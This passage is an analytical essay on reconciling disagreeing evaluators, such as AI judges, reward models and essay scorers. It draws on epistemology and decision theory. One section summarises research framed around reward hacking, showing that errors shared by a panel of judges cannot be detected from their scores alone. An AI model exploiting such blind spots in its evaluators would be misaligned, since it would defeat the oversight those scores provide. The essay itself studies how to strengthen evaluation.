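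6. A moves to 27/36 = 3/4.

Nearly every time A or B repeated an estimate, it conveyed something new, although someone who stopped listening after the fifth step would think they were ignoring each other. They agree on 3/4, not on the average of their estimates. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite series of announcements could come from two perfectly rational people with the same priors, provided that when one is certain, the other immediately agrees. A few rounds without movement are therefore weak evidence that anyone has reasoned badly, unless one evaluator reports 0 and the other then reports 1.

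If A and B would keep disagreeing no matter how long they talked, at least one assumption must be false. They may have different priors. One of them may reason imperfectly, or may believe that the other does. Or their opinions may never become common knowledge, for example because A doubts that B is sincere. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out further assumptions in Aumann's proof, such as that it is common knowledge that both update by the standard rule. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), think such gaps matter less, because similar results hold when many of the assumptions are relaxed.

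If strict epistemic peers disagree, they must have different priors or at least one of them must have reasoned imperfectly. If A and B had the same evidence and the same priors, and neither made a mistake, they would have had the same credence before they spoke, so missing common knowledge can't explain their disagreement. In practice, though, it is hard to be sure that two evaluators noticed the same evidence.

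### Sharing reasons

Exchanging credences can convey less than exchanging evidence. An online review of the 1982 paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in secret. Each has a credence of 1/6 that the numbers match. Telling each other this doesn't help, but comparing the dice settles the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare in theory. If the dice were slightly unfair, each possible roll would lead to a slightly different credence, which would reveal the number. Evaluators who round their scores don't report such small differences.

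A listener also can't tell from a credence alone how much evidence is behind it, and so can't tell how far to move their own. In another of Aumann's examples, a credence of 2/3 that a coin will land heads could come from seeing one head in one toss or three heads in four.

Agreement after a discussion is not always a good sign either. The same review distinguishes evaluators who infer what the other must have seen from those who haggle until both accept a number. Levi objected to the second kind of bargain.

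If two competent evaluators share their evidence and arguments and still disagree, the main remaining explanations are bias, different standards, and evidence that permits more than one verdict.

### When one or both are biased

For the essay that A scores at 5 and B at 8, the long-run gap between their scores shows how much their biases differ, but not what each bias is.

| A's bias | B's bias | True quality | Error of the average, 6.5 |
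|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1.5 | 6.5 | none |
| 0 | +3 | 5 | 1.5 too high |
| −3 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 too low |
| +2 | +5 | 3 | 3.5 too high |

The average here is an estimate of a fact, and further readings don't reduce its error. Someone who suspends judgment between 5 and 8 admits not knowing which evaluator is biased, and that range includes the true quality in the first three rows. In the last row it doesn't, because both evaluators are too generous, as they might be if they had learned from the same teacher.

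There is a correct answer to whether a source supports the claim that cites it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight AI judges on this kind of task and treats their disagreements as noise, which a developer can reduce by combining judges. That is reasonable for random errors and for biases in opposite directions. But where the judges disagreed, no single model reliably matched the adjudicated label, and the paper concludes that human adjudication is essential in those cases.

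### When the evidence permits both verdicts

Kelly describes two people with the same evidence for a hypothesis. One has a credence of 0.7 and the other a slightly lower one. Both credences are reasonable, and both people knew before they met that someone could reasonably be a little more or less confident than they were. When they compare notes, they find only a difference they already knew could be reasonable, so it is hard to see why either should change their credence.

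A defender of equal weight can reply that the case is impossible. According to the Uniqueness Thesis, any body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence in a claim rational, so at least one of the two has made a mistake. Kelly finds the thesis more plausible for all-or-nothing belief than for credences, where even the slightest departure from the right number would be irrational. The thesis resembles a view Aumann takes from the economist John Harsanyi, that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Someone who rejects the Uniqueness Thesis has less reason to expect two rational evaluators to share priors, and so less reason to expect them to agree in the end.

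Kelly's case is convincing for small differences. It is harder to believe that, on the same evidence, A could reasonably think an answer is three times as likely to be wrong as right while B could reasonably think the reverse.

If the evidence permits both verdicts, their average may be a third reasonable opinion, but the evidence doesn't favour it over the other two. Averaging could still improve the evaluators' Brier scores over many cases. Aumann thinks that reconciling credences makes sense when it is an indirect way of exchanging information, but not when people have "innate" differences in their priors. Suspending judgment means accepting as reasonable every credence in the range the evidence permits. But the two verdicts may span only part of that range. If the evidence permits anything from 0.5 to 0.8, credences of 0.68 and 0.70 leave out most of it.

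### When they apply different standards

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia came into being in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Two evaluators could know all this and still give different answers because they interpret the question differently. The average of their answers, 1960, is wrong on either interpretation. Suspending judgment between the two dates is no better, since neither evaluator doubts what happened. They need to say which event they mean.

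Different values can produce the same kind of disagreement. Suppose A and B agree that an essay's argument deserves 5 and its prose deserves 8, but A thinks only the argument should count and B thinks only the prose should. The average, 6.5, is the score under a third standard that weights the two equally. That may be a fair compromise, and a school might have good reasons to adopt it. But the accuracy argument for averaging doesn't apply, because there is no true score for the average to be closer to.

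When the evaluators use different standards, more evidence about the essay would not help, so suspending judgment can only mean being undecided about which standard to use. If nobody has to choose a standard yet, reporting both scores with the standard used for each is more informative than reporting the average or the range.

An average of many people's scores can still estimate a fact about those people, such as how much they like the essay overall. That average then depends on whom the developer asks. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines whether the choice of annotator population changes the results of AI evaluations, and reports large disagreements between populations about individual items. Asking experts doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something to understand, not just a fault in the data.

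### What annotators disagree about

Developers usually train reward models on many annotators' judgments of AI responses, and the standard methods treat disagreement as noise. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context, which is anything that influences annotators' choices but doesn't appear in the data. Later work has examined what these influences are.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Leaving out ties and cases where everyone's preference was slight, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some of the causes the researchers found are below, and one disagreement can have several.

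| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. Disagreements like this look more like differences in standards than mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues identified the causes by reading examples from existing annotations, so they couldn't check whether annotators would make the same choice again. They also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the disagreements may therefore be noise.

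They also trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which use a five-point scale. When annotators agreed which response was better, the model favoured one response by 1.57 points on average. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, it still favoured one by 1.34 points. Someone who saw only the model's scores could hardly tell which comparisons the annotators had disagreed on.

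*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate errors from real disagreement before training. It filters out logically inconsistent labels and represents the remaining differences as a probability distribution over scores. Its example of real disagreement is mild: two annotators prefer the same response but disagree on whether the rejected one is "normal" or "bad". The disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied are harder to classify, because each annotator's choice can be consistent even though the choices conflict.

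Some apparent disagreement may exist only because annotators have to pick a winner. Chua and colleagues let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately, with three participants for each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses. The response in one of the three positions had the most support on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

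The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted the same share at random, at least two responses would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The figure shows that people often accept more than one response, but not that their choices reflect coherent points of view. Evidence for that has to come from the reasons participants wrote down.

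In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and compared the mean ratings with scores from reward models and AI judges. The models' scores tracked the human means less well among responses that people rated as similar in quality and among those they disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models' scores don't account for several responses being equally good.

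Part of this drop would occur with any scoring method. When responses have nearly the same mean rating, more of the difference between their means is due to chance, so even a good scorer correlates less with those means. Disputed responses have the same problem, because their means are less precise and tend to lie near the middle of the scale. Using the mean as the target also hides the disagreement, since a model could match every mean without showing which responses people disagreed about.

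## What follows when it is unclear which evaluator is more reliable?

A and B counted as peers because their past records were equally good. Often a developer has no records to compare, and not knowing how two evaluators compare is different from knowing that they are equally reliable. Let w be the weight that A's verdict of 1/4 deserves. B's verdict of 3/4 then deserves 1 − w, and the combined credence is

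w × ¼ + (1 − w) × ¾ = ¾ − w/2

| What the developer knows about w | Combined credence |
|---|---|
| It is exactly 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It lies between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| It is at least 1/2, because A is no worse than B | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Nothing | 1/4 to 3/4 |

The average is the single answer only in the first row. In the third row, the average is one end of the range, so a developer who averages gives B the most weight B could deserve. Suspending judgment across the whole interval is appropriate only in the last row, because any knowledge of the weights rules out part of it.

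### Does ignorance justify equal weights?

A Bayesian can reply that the developer can still reach a single credence without knowing the weight w. The developer should spread probability over the possible values of w, which gives a combined credence of ¾ minus half the mean of w. Any distribution that is symmetric around 1/2 has a mean of 1/2, so the result is again the average. This holds whether the developer thinks all weights are equally likely or thinks that one evaluator deserves all the weight but has no idea which.

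The argument for a symmetric distribution is that the names "A" and "B" carry no information. If the developer knows nothing else that distinguishes the evaluators, swapping their names should not change the distribution, so their expected weights must be equal. Kelly accepts a similar conclusion for a third party who knows only that two equally well-informed people have credences of 0.2 and 0.8. He thinks a credence of 0.5 is at least as reasonable for the third party as any other.

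This argument depends entirely on the swap. Treating every possibility as equally likely can't replace it, because the answer then depends on which ratio the developer uses. Suppose the developer considers the ratio of A's weight to B's and treats every value from 0 to 2 as equally likely. The combined credence is then 0.52. If the developer does the same with the ratio of B's weight to A's, it is 0.48.

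The swap also works only if the developer can't tell the evaluators apart. Suppose A is a larger model and B a newer one, and the developer doesn't know whether size or newness matters more for this task. Swapping them changes the situation, because the larger model would have given 3/4 instead of 1/4. To assign equal expected weights, the developer must then judge that the two differences balance, which is a claim about the models that doesn't follow from ignorance. So the Bayesian reply succeeds for two evaluators that differ only in name, but most pairs of AI judges differ in other ways.

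Even when 1/2 is the right credence, it can be more or less resilient, in Lewis's sense. Suppose the weight w is the same for every answer that A scores at 1/4 and B at 3/4, and the developer checks ten of these answers and finds only two correct. If the developer's credence of 1/2 that another such answer is correct came from knowing w, it stays at 1/2, but if it came from treating every weight as equally likely, it falls to about 0.36.

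Using an interval here can lead to belief inertia, where new evidence doesn't change the range. If each probability function in the developer's credal set is certain of its own value of w, the range stays at 1/4 to 3/4 whatever the results of the checks.

### Does the original evidence still count?

A bystander who sees only the two scores can only decide how to weight them. But A and B have also read the answer, and Kelly argues that its contents should still affect their judgments after they have compared verdicts. In his example, you and a peer share a substantial body of evidence that supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. You respond with 0.2 and your peer with 0.8. If you both move to 0.5, the evidence itself doesn't affect where you end up, because you would have reached 0.5 from those two credences whatever it supported.

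He thinks the result is worse when both people are wrong. Suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but one peer has a credence of 0.7 and the other 0.9, and they average to 0.8. According to the Equal Weight View, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for them, although neither had good reason to be confident before they met and neither has told the other anything new about the evidence.

Kelly calls his alternative the Total Evidence View. After the first pair compare verdicts, their evidence consists of the original material and two verdicts that point in opposite directions. The verdicts move the reasonable credence toward 1/2 but not all the way, so it ends up between 0.2 and 0.5, because two verdicts add only a little to a substantial body of evidence. As more peers reach their own verdicts independently, the verdicts count for more and eventually swamp the original evidence.

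Elkin and Wheeler take Kelly to be defending the steadfast response, on the grounds that a dispute between two people supplies too little higher-order evidence to change anyone's mind. They reply that a lack of higher-order evidence is not a lack of all evidence, and that someone who doesn't revise their view treats a peer's verdict as irrelevant. This is a good objection to the steadfast response, but Kelly rejects that response too. He imagines a mathematician who has found a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom call it unsound. He argues that she should become less confident, even though she is right, and that she should lose a little confidence after the first rejection, because if she could ignore that one, she could ignore the second for the same reason, and so on.

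How far a single peer should change your judgment is still disputed. His objection applies to suspending judgment as much as to averaging, because the interval from 1/4 to 3/4 depends only on the two verdicts and would be the same whatever the answer contained.

Defenders of equal weight can say that neither peer can tell who read the evidence correctly. Kelly disagrees, arguing that someone who recognises what the evidence supports has a better justification for thinking so than someone who misjudges it, even if both feel equally sure. That may be true of A and B, but it helps a developer no more than the right-reasons view did.

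The developer can still read the answer. This adds a third verdict, which may be wrong in the same way as one of the others, but it sometimes turns up something easy to check. Kelly similarly argues that when a diner announces a share of $450, the total bill is such strong evidence against that amount that a peer's opinion hardly matters.

### Can disagreements show who is more reliable?

Kelly also thinks that a long series of disputes can give you a reason to stop regarding someone as a peer. If you usually read the evidence better than your friend, and you hold your views because you see what it supports, you can reasonably conclude that you are the better judge. Elga meant his argument about the hundred disagreements to rule this out. Kelly replies that Elga assumes a fixed policy, such as being 70% confident of being right in every dispute. The Total Evidence View sets no fixed percentage,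 and in some disputes it implies that you are probably the one who made the mistake.

In a related proposal, the philosopher David Enoch argues that when you are one of the parties, you may count the dispute as a mistake on your peer's record and reduce your trust in the peer more than your trust in yourself. Justin objects that this counts the disagreement twice, first as a sign that you may be wrong and then as a sign that your peer is.

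The double use doesn't seem to be the problem. Suppose a developer expects each of two judges to be right on 3/4 of answers, and holds this opinion about as firmly as if each had been right on three of four checked answers. The judges then give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question. One of them is now right on four of five and the other on three of five, and either could be the better one, so the expected reliability of each falls to

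½ × ⅘ + ½ × ⅗ = 0.70

One dispute is a reason to trust both judges less. Enoch's claim that trust in one should fall further than trust in the other needs a defence, and a developer who is not a party to the dispute doesn't have one. A hundred disputes in which nobody checked who was right would lower the developer's trust in both judges without showing which is better.

### What a gap between two scores measures

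Equally reliable evaluators can also make the same mistakes. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that are true because of how the world is, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. If students believe something because their teacher does, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion, so it would be a mistake to give much weight to how many philosophers are on each side.

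*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyzes this problem mathematically for panels of AI judges and reward models. Suppose two evaluators use the same scale and make errors e₁ and e₂ on an answer. The error of their average is (e₁ + e₂)/2, but the gap between their scores is e₁ − e₂, because the true quality cancels. So two biased essay graders could differ by the same amount whether their average was exactly right or far too high.

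Each evaluator's error has a part that both share and a part unique to that evaluator. The shared part stays in the average but doesn't affect the gap between their scores. The individual parts create the gap and partly cancel in the average. The table shows the typical size (standard deviation) of each quantity, in points, for two imaginary pairs of evaluators.

| | Shared error | Each evaluator's own error | Gap between scores | Error of the average |
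|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar evaluators | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Different evaluators | 0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The similar evaluators have the worse average, even though they seem more trustworthy because they rarely differ by much. The size of the gap between two evaluators therefore doesn't show by itself how good their average is. If we hold the evaluators' individual accuracy fixed, a wider gap goes with a better average, which restates the accuracy argument for averaging. If we don't know their individual accuracy, a wide gap could also mean that both evaluators are poor.

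Shared errors also limit what suspending judgment can do. The width of the interval between the two scores depends on the errors that differ, so a shared error moves the interval without widening it. A developer who sets aside the answers with wide gaps and trusts the rest is therefore sorting by the errors that averaging reduces, and can end up trusting answers with large shared errors. The gaps may still be useful if difficult answers tend to cause both kinds of error, but the developer would have to test that.

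### How many evaluators is a panel worth?

Let ρ be the correlation between two evaluators' errors. It is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. For J evaluators whose individual errors have the same variance σ², the variance of the average's error is

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

With J independent evaluators it would be σ²/J. A correlated panel is therefore as good as a smaller independent panel of size

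J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

which Afrin and Shihab call the effective number. Two evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 count as 2/1.5, or 1.33.

| Evaluators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

The effective number of evaluators never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them, no matter how many the developer adds. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred evaluators are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones. Afrin and Shihab tested real models and found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators.

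The formula requires the correlation between the evaluators' errors, but a developer can observe only the correlation between their scores. Two excellent evaluators will have highly correlated scores simply because both track answer quality.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can work out the shared error from the evaluators' scores alone. The proof is short:

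1. Every score is the true quality of the answer plus the evaluator's error.
2. Choose any number h for each answer. Add h to the answer's quality and subtract h from every evaluator's error.
3. Each score stays the same, since (quality + h) + (error − h) = quality + error.
4. Anything the developer calculates from the scores, such as a gap or a correlation, also stays the same.
5. But the error of the average has changed by h.

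The developer therefore has no way to tell the two situations apart. In this example, A and B score four answers.

| Answer | A's score | B's score | Quality if they share no error | Quality if they share a bias toward length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Long | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Short | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Short | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

If A and B have no shared error, the long answers are better and the averages are exactly right. If both evaluators give long answers two points too many and short answers two points too few, the short answers are better and the averages rank the two kinds in the wrong order. The scores are the same in both cases. Having A and B score the answers again wouldn't help, because a fixed bias would affect the new scores too. Adding evaluators with the same bias wouldn't help either.

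To distinguish the cases, the developer needs either an assumption about how the evaluators err or a measure of quality from outside the panel, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. The anchor could be an exact check of the answer or the score of a judge that isn't on the panel. But if a single imperfect anchor rates an answer one point too low, every evaluator on the panel seems to rate it one point too high, which looks just like a shared error.

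The remedy is to use two anchors whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. Let e be the error of the panel's average on an answer, and let n₁ and n₂ be the errors of the anchors. Measured against the anchors, the average seems to be off by e − n₁ and e − n₂. Multiplying these gives

(e − n₁)(e − n₂) = e² − en₁ − en₂ + n₁n₂

If the errors are unrelated and centred on zero, the last three terms average to zero over many answers, leaving the mean squared error of the panel's average. In a simulation where the true value was 0.625, the estimate from a single anchor was too high by about the variance of that anchor's error, while the estimate from two anchors was within 0.002 of the true value.

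The method fails badly if the anchors share the panel's bias. If e, n₁ and n₂ are all the same preference for long answers, both differences are zero and the panel appears to have no error. Two language models trained on similar data could easily come close to this.

Unrelated anchors that also measure the same quality are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two possible anchors from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, where the two models tended slightly towards opposite rankings. They also tried to put an upper limit on a real panel's error, using mathematics problems with known answers. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimate of the error variance, 0.017. They calculate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.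 The remedy is sound in theory, but so far it has worked only on simulated data.

### Disagreement about how to respond to disagreement

Philosophers who have studied these arguments for years still disagree about how people should respond when a peer disagrees with them. This is a problem for the view that peers should compromise, because its supporters would then seem to have to compromise with the philosophers who reject it. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, calls this the problem of self-undermining.

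Suppose A thinks that a peer's verdict deserves a weight of 0.5, while B thinks that it deserves 0.2. A's rule requires a move from 1/4 to 1/2 on whether the answer is correct. It also requires A to meet B halfway about the rule, which gives a weight of 0.35. With that weight, A should move only to

0.35 × ¾ + 0.65 × ¼ = 0.425

So A's rule seems to recommend both 0.5 and 0.425. The steadfast response and the extreme version of the right-reasons view avoid this problem because neither requires its defenders to compromise when others dispute it. This doesn't make either view more plausible, since a rule of trusting the taller evaluator would also avoid the problem.

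Elga proposes exempting the rule from its own advice, so that A stays at 0.5. He argues that any basic rule for forming beliefs has to be dogmatic about its own correctness. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's example of a consumer magazine, which can't consistently recommend a rival's ratings over its own and still expect readers to follow its other recommendations. Weintraub replies that a magazine can't simply declare itself the best either, but has to earn that rating by its usual tests. She also doubts that equal weight is a basic rule, since its defenders give elaborate arguments for it. Christensen adds that people are as likely to make mistakes about disagreement as about anything else, so an exemption for this one topic is hard to defend.

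Christensen at first accepted the conflict as a dilemma between two ideals: taking evidence of your own mistakes seriously, and keeping your credences in line with what you think is rational. He later argued that violating the second can be perfectly rational, so A could move to 0.5 while thinking that some other credence is more rational. Philosophers call this akrasia, which Justin, quoting Henderson, describes as having an attitude that you think you ought not to have. Justin treats it as a cost of keeping the two levels apart. A could think that both verdicts are equally likely to be right and still keep a credence of 1/4, but that would be odd.

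Weintraub grants that akrasia may be rational in some of Christensen's cases, such as a dispute with someone who values thinking for oneself more than being accurate. You can then suspect that your credence is irrational by that person's standard without suspecting that it is inaccurate. But A and B both want only to be accurate, and they disagree about whether a weight of 0.5 or 0.2 is more accurate. If A comes to think that 0.35 is more accurate, A has no reason to keep using 0.5.

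The philosopher John Pittard proposes that A can defer to an opponent in two ways, by moving toward the opponent's credence or by reasoning as the opponent would. If they disagree about the equal weight rule and the opponent thinks that nobody should ever change their credence because of a disagreement, A defers in the second way by not changing A's credence in the rule, so A may keep it. Weintraub objects that this is hardly deferring, because A would follow the opponent's reasoning once but keep using equal weight in every later dispute.

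Her own solution is to settle the two disputes in order. An evaluator who doubts their rule for handling disagreements should revise it before using it, just as a driver who suspects faulty brakes checks them before driving. A first moves to a weight of 0.35 and then uses it to reach 0.425. The old rule no longer applies by then, so A never has conflicting instructions.

This removes the contradiction, but it leaves a question about the first step. A used a weight of 0.5 to arrive at 0.35, and Weintraub says that people should, where possible, correct their earlier responses to fit the revised rule. If that includes A's response to the dispute about the rule, A needs a weight x that recommends itself:

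x = 0.5 − 0.3x

The solution is about 0.38, which moves A to 0.44 on the original question. So a consistent compromise exists, but B, starting from 0.2 and reasoning the same way, would get a weight of about 0.29.

Suspending judgment, by contrast, is stable when A is unsure which response is right. Suppose A can't decide whether to stay at 1/4, move to 1/2, or leave open everything from 1/4 to 3/4. If A treats all three responses as possibly right, everything from 1/4 to 3/4 stays open, which is the same result as suspending judgment. This stability isn't evidence that the interval is the right response, since leaving open everything from 0 to 1 would be even more stable.

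## How can one act while judgment is suspended?

A developer who leaves open every credence from A's 1/4 to B's 3/4 still has to do something with the answer. Suppose that accepting it gains 1 if it is correct and loses 1 if it isn't, while rejecting it gains and loses nothing. The developer can also pay a cost c for a check that always finds the truth, and then accept the answer only if it is correct. Standard decision theory tells someone with a single credence p to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities:

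- accept: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1
- reject: 0
- check: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c = p − c

Checking is better than rejecting if p is above c, and better than accepting if p is below 1 − c. If c, the loss from checking, is 0.1, then checking is the best option for every credence p from 0.1 to 0.9. That range includes the whole interval, so a developer who suspends judgment will run the check, and so will one who averages the scores.

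If the check costs 0.3, the best option depends on the credence.

| Credence | Accept | Reject | Check | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.05 | reject |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | check |
| 3/4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | accept |

A developer who averages will still check. One who suspends judgment needs a rule for choosing with a range of credences.

### Three rules

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability function in the credal set. (Levi adds a second condition, based on the person's values, that may exclude some of these options.) At a cost of 0.3, E-admissibility permits all three options, because rejecting is best for probabilities below 0.3, checking is best from 0.3 to 0.7, and accepting is best above 0.7.

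This result holds only if the set includes the values between the two verdicts. If it contains only 1/4 and 3/4, accepting and rejecting are E-admissible but checking is not, even though checking is never more than 0.05 worse than the best option. This is a practical reason to include the whole interval, as Levi wanted.

Worst-case choice, or maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected value across the interval is highest. The lowest values are −0.50 for accepting, 0 for rejecting and −0.05 for checking, so the developer should reject.

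Under minimax regret, one chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. Accepting falls short by 0.50 if the right credence is 1/4, and rejecting falls short by 0.50 if it is 3/4. Checking never falls short by more than 0.05, so the developer should check.

| Cost of the check | Averaging | Worst-case choice | Minimax regret | E-admissibility permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
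| 0.1 | check | check | check | checking only |
| 0.3 | check | reject | check | all three |
| 0.6 | accept or reject | reject | check | accepting or rejecting |

Worst-case choice is hard to defend at a cost of 0.3. It avoids an expected loss of 0.05 if A is right, but gives up an expected gain of 0.45 if B is. In this problem, it always leads to the same choice as adopting A's credence, because no option gets worse as the answer becomes more likely to be correct. A developer who adopted the rule to avoid favouring either evaluator would therefore be acting on A's lower credence.

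When checking costs 0.6, minimax regret recommends it even though it isn't the best option at any credence. Tossing a fair coin to decide between accepting and rejecting has an expected value of p − 1/2, while checking has an expected value of p − 0.6, so the coin is better whatever the credence. If the developer includes the coin among the options, minimax regret also favours the coin.

Often the developer doesn't need any of these rules. If a correct acceptance gains G and a wrong one loses L, and no check is available, accepting is better than rejecting whenever the credence is above

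L / (G + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1, this threshold is 1/2, which lies inside the interval. If a wrong acceptance loses 1/4, the threshold is 1/5. Accepting then has an expected value of 1/16 at A's credence and 11/16 at B's, so both evaluators would accept. If a wrong acceptance loses 4, the threshold is 4/5 and both would reject. The developer does not have to settle the dispute in either case, so it makes sense to calculate the threshold before spending anything on a third opinion.

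### Elga's two bets

A range of credences can cause trouble when decisions come one after another. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives an example in which you are offered two bets on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow".

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Second bet | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

You know in advance that you will get the second offer right after you decide on the first. Your opinion about rain won't change in between, and you care only about money. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person will accept at least one bet, because rejecting both leaves you $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not it rains.

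Someone with a single credence p in rain always satisfies this premise. The first bet is worth 15 − 25p and the second is worth 25p − 10. It makes sense to reject the first only if p is at least 0.6 and the second only if p is at most 0.4, so no single credence justifies rejecting both. Now suppose your credence ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. (Elga uses 10% to 80%.) The value of each bet then ranges from −$3.75 to $8.75, and E-admissibility permits you to reject each one when it is offered, so you could reject both and miss a guaranteed $5.

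Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise credences. He considers four ways to avoid this conclusion:

- You could bet according to the midpoint of your range. For A and B, this means betting like someone who averages. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin to justify an exact credence, it is also too thin to justify an exact price. With a range from 10% to 80%, you would have to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45.
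- Rejecting the first bet could narrow your range to the credences that favour rejecting it. But then someone who chose to wear a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, although the choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.
- When you reject the first bet, you could form a plan to accept the second. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. The second bet has the same consequences for her whether or not she was offered the first, so he sees no reason for her to treat it differently.
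- You could say that each rejection is rational but the sequence of two is not. Elga gives the same reply, because the earlier offer would again change what Sally may do with the second bet.

Levi accepted the consequence that Elga finds absurd. He thought a rational person did not have to use the same probability function in two separate decisions. In reply to a remark that only a coward would refuse both sides of a bet, Seidenfeld wrote that "cowards may be rational". Elga admits he has no further argument against people who find it reasonable to reject both bets.

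Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga has not established everything his argument needs.

Elga later corrected part of the argument himself. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that worst-case choice escapes it if you think ahead. With a range from 1/4 to 3/4, the reasoning is:

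1. If you have accepted the first bet, accepting the second guarantees $5, while rejecting it leaves you with a bet that could be worth −$3.75. You would accept.
2. If you have rejected the first bet, the second could be worth −$3.75 and rejecting it is worth 0. You would reject.
3. So accepting the first bet leads to a certain $5 and rejecting it leads to nothing. You should accept both.

Another drawback of worst-case choice is that it can require you to pay to avoid information. In the painted coin example from the discussion of dilation, seeing the label turns A and B's credence of 1/2 in heads into a range from 1/4 to 3/4. Suppose a bet wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. Before they look, its expected value is 50 cents. After they look, its lowest expected value is ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 2 = −$0.75, so they would reject it whichever label they saw. They should therefore be willing to pay up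 to 50 cents to decide before looking.

The two bets are a good argument against applying E-admissibility to one case at a time, but a weaker one against intervals. If you choose between all four combinations of accepting and rejecting at once, no credence makes rejecting both bets the best option, so E-admissibility forbids it. A developer can choose this way by fixing a policy for a whole batch of answers before processing any. Elga's objection to plans depends on Sally being free to reconsider when the second bet arrives, but software that applies a fixed policy doesn't reconsider.

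### Sending a split verdict to a third reader

The developer's check was perfect, but institutions that collect verdicts usually must rely on another fallible evaluator. Many testing agencies have two people score each essay and call in a third if they disagree. Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, used essays from Pennsylvania to test how much the third scorer helps. Each of 1,719 students wrote four essays, and two separate teams of three scorers scored every essay on five aspects, from 1 to 4. Because each team had already given every essay a third score, Hill could apply different rules to the same essays and see how often the two teams reached the same result.

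| | Two scores added together | Third score after any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Essays needing a third score | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the teams' totals | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average difference between the teams' totals | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Essays passed by one team and failed by the other | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Adding two scores ranks the essays the same way as averaging them, so the first column shows how well averaging did. The third scorers added a great deal of work but barely improved consistency.

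Part of the explanation may be how the rule used the third score. If two scorers give 2 and 3, a third will usually agree with one of them, and the majority score wins. That is the median of the three scores, and a median makes poor use of them. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is

- 0.71 for the mean of two scores
- 0.67 for the median of three
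- 0.58 for the mean of three

The median reduces the typical error by about 5%, close to the small improvement Hill found. Averaging all three scores would reduce it by 18%. So if a developer already has a third score, averaging it with the others is usually better than using it as a tie-breaker, unless one of the three is a gross error.

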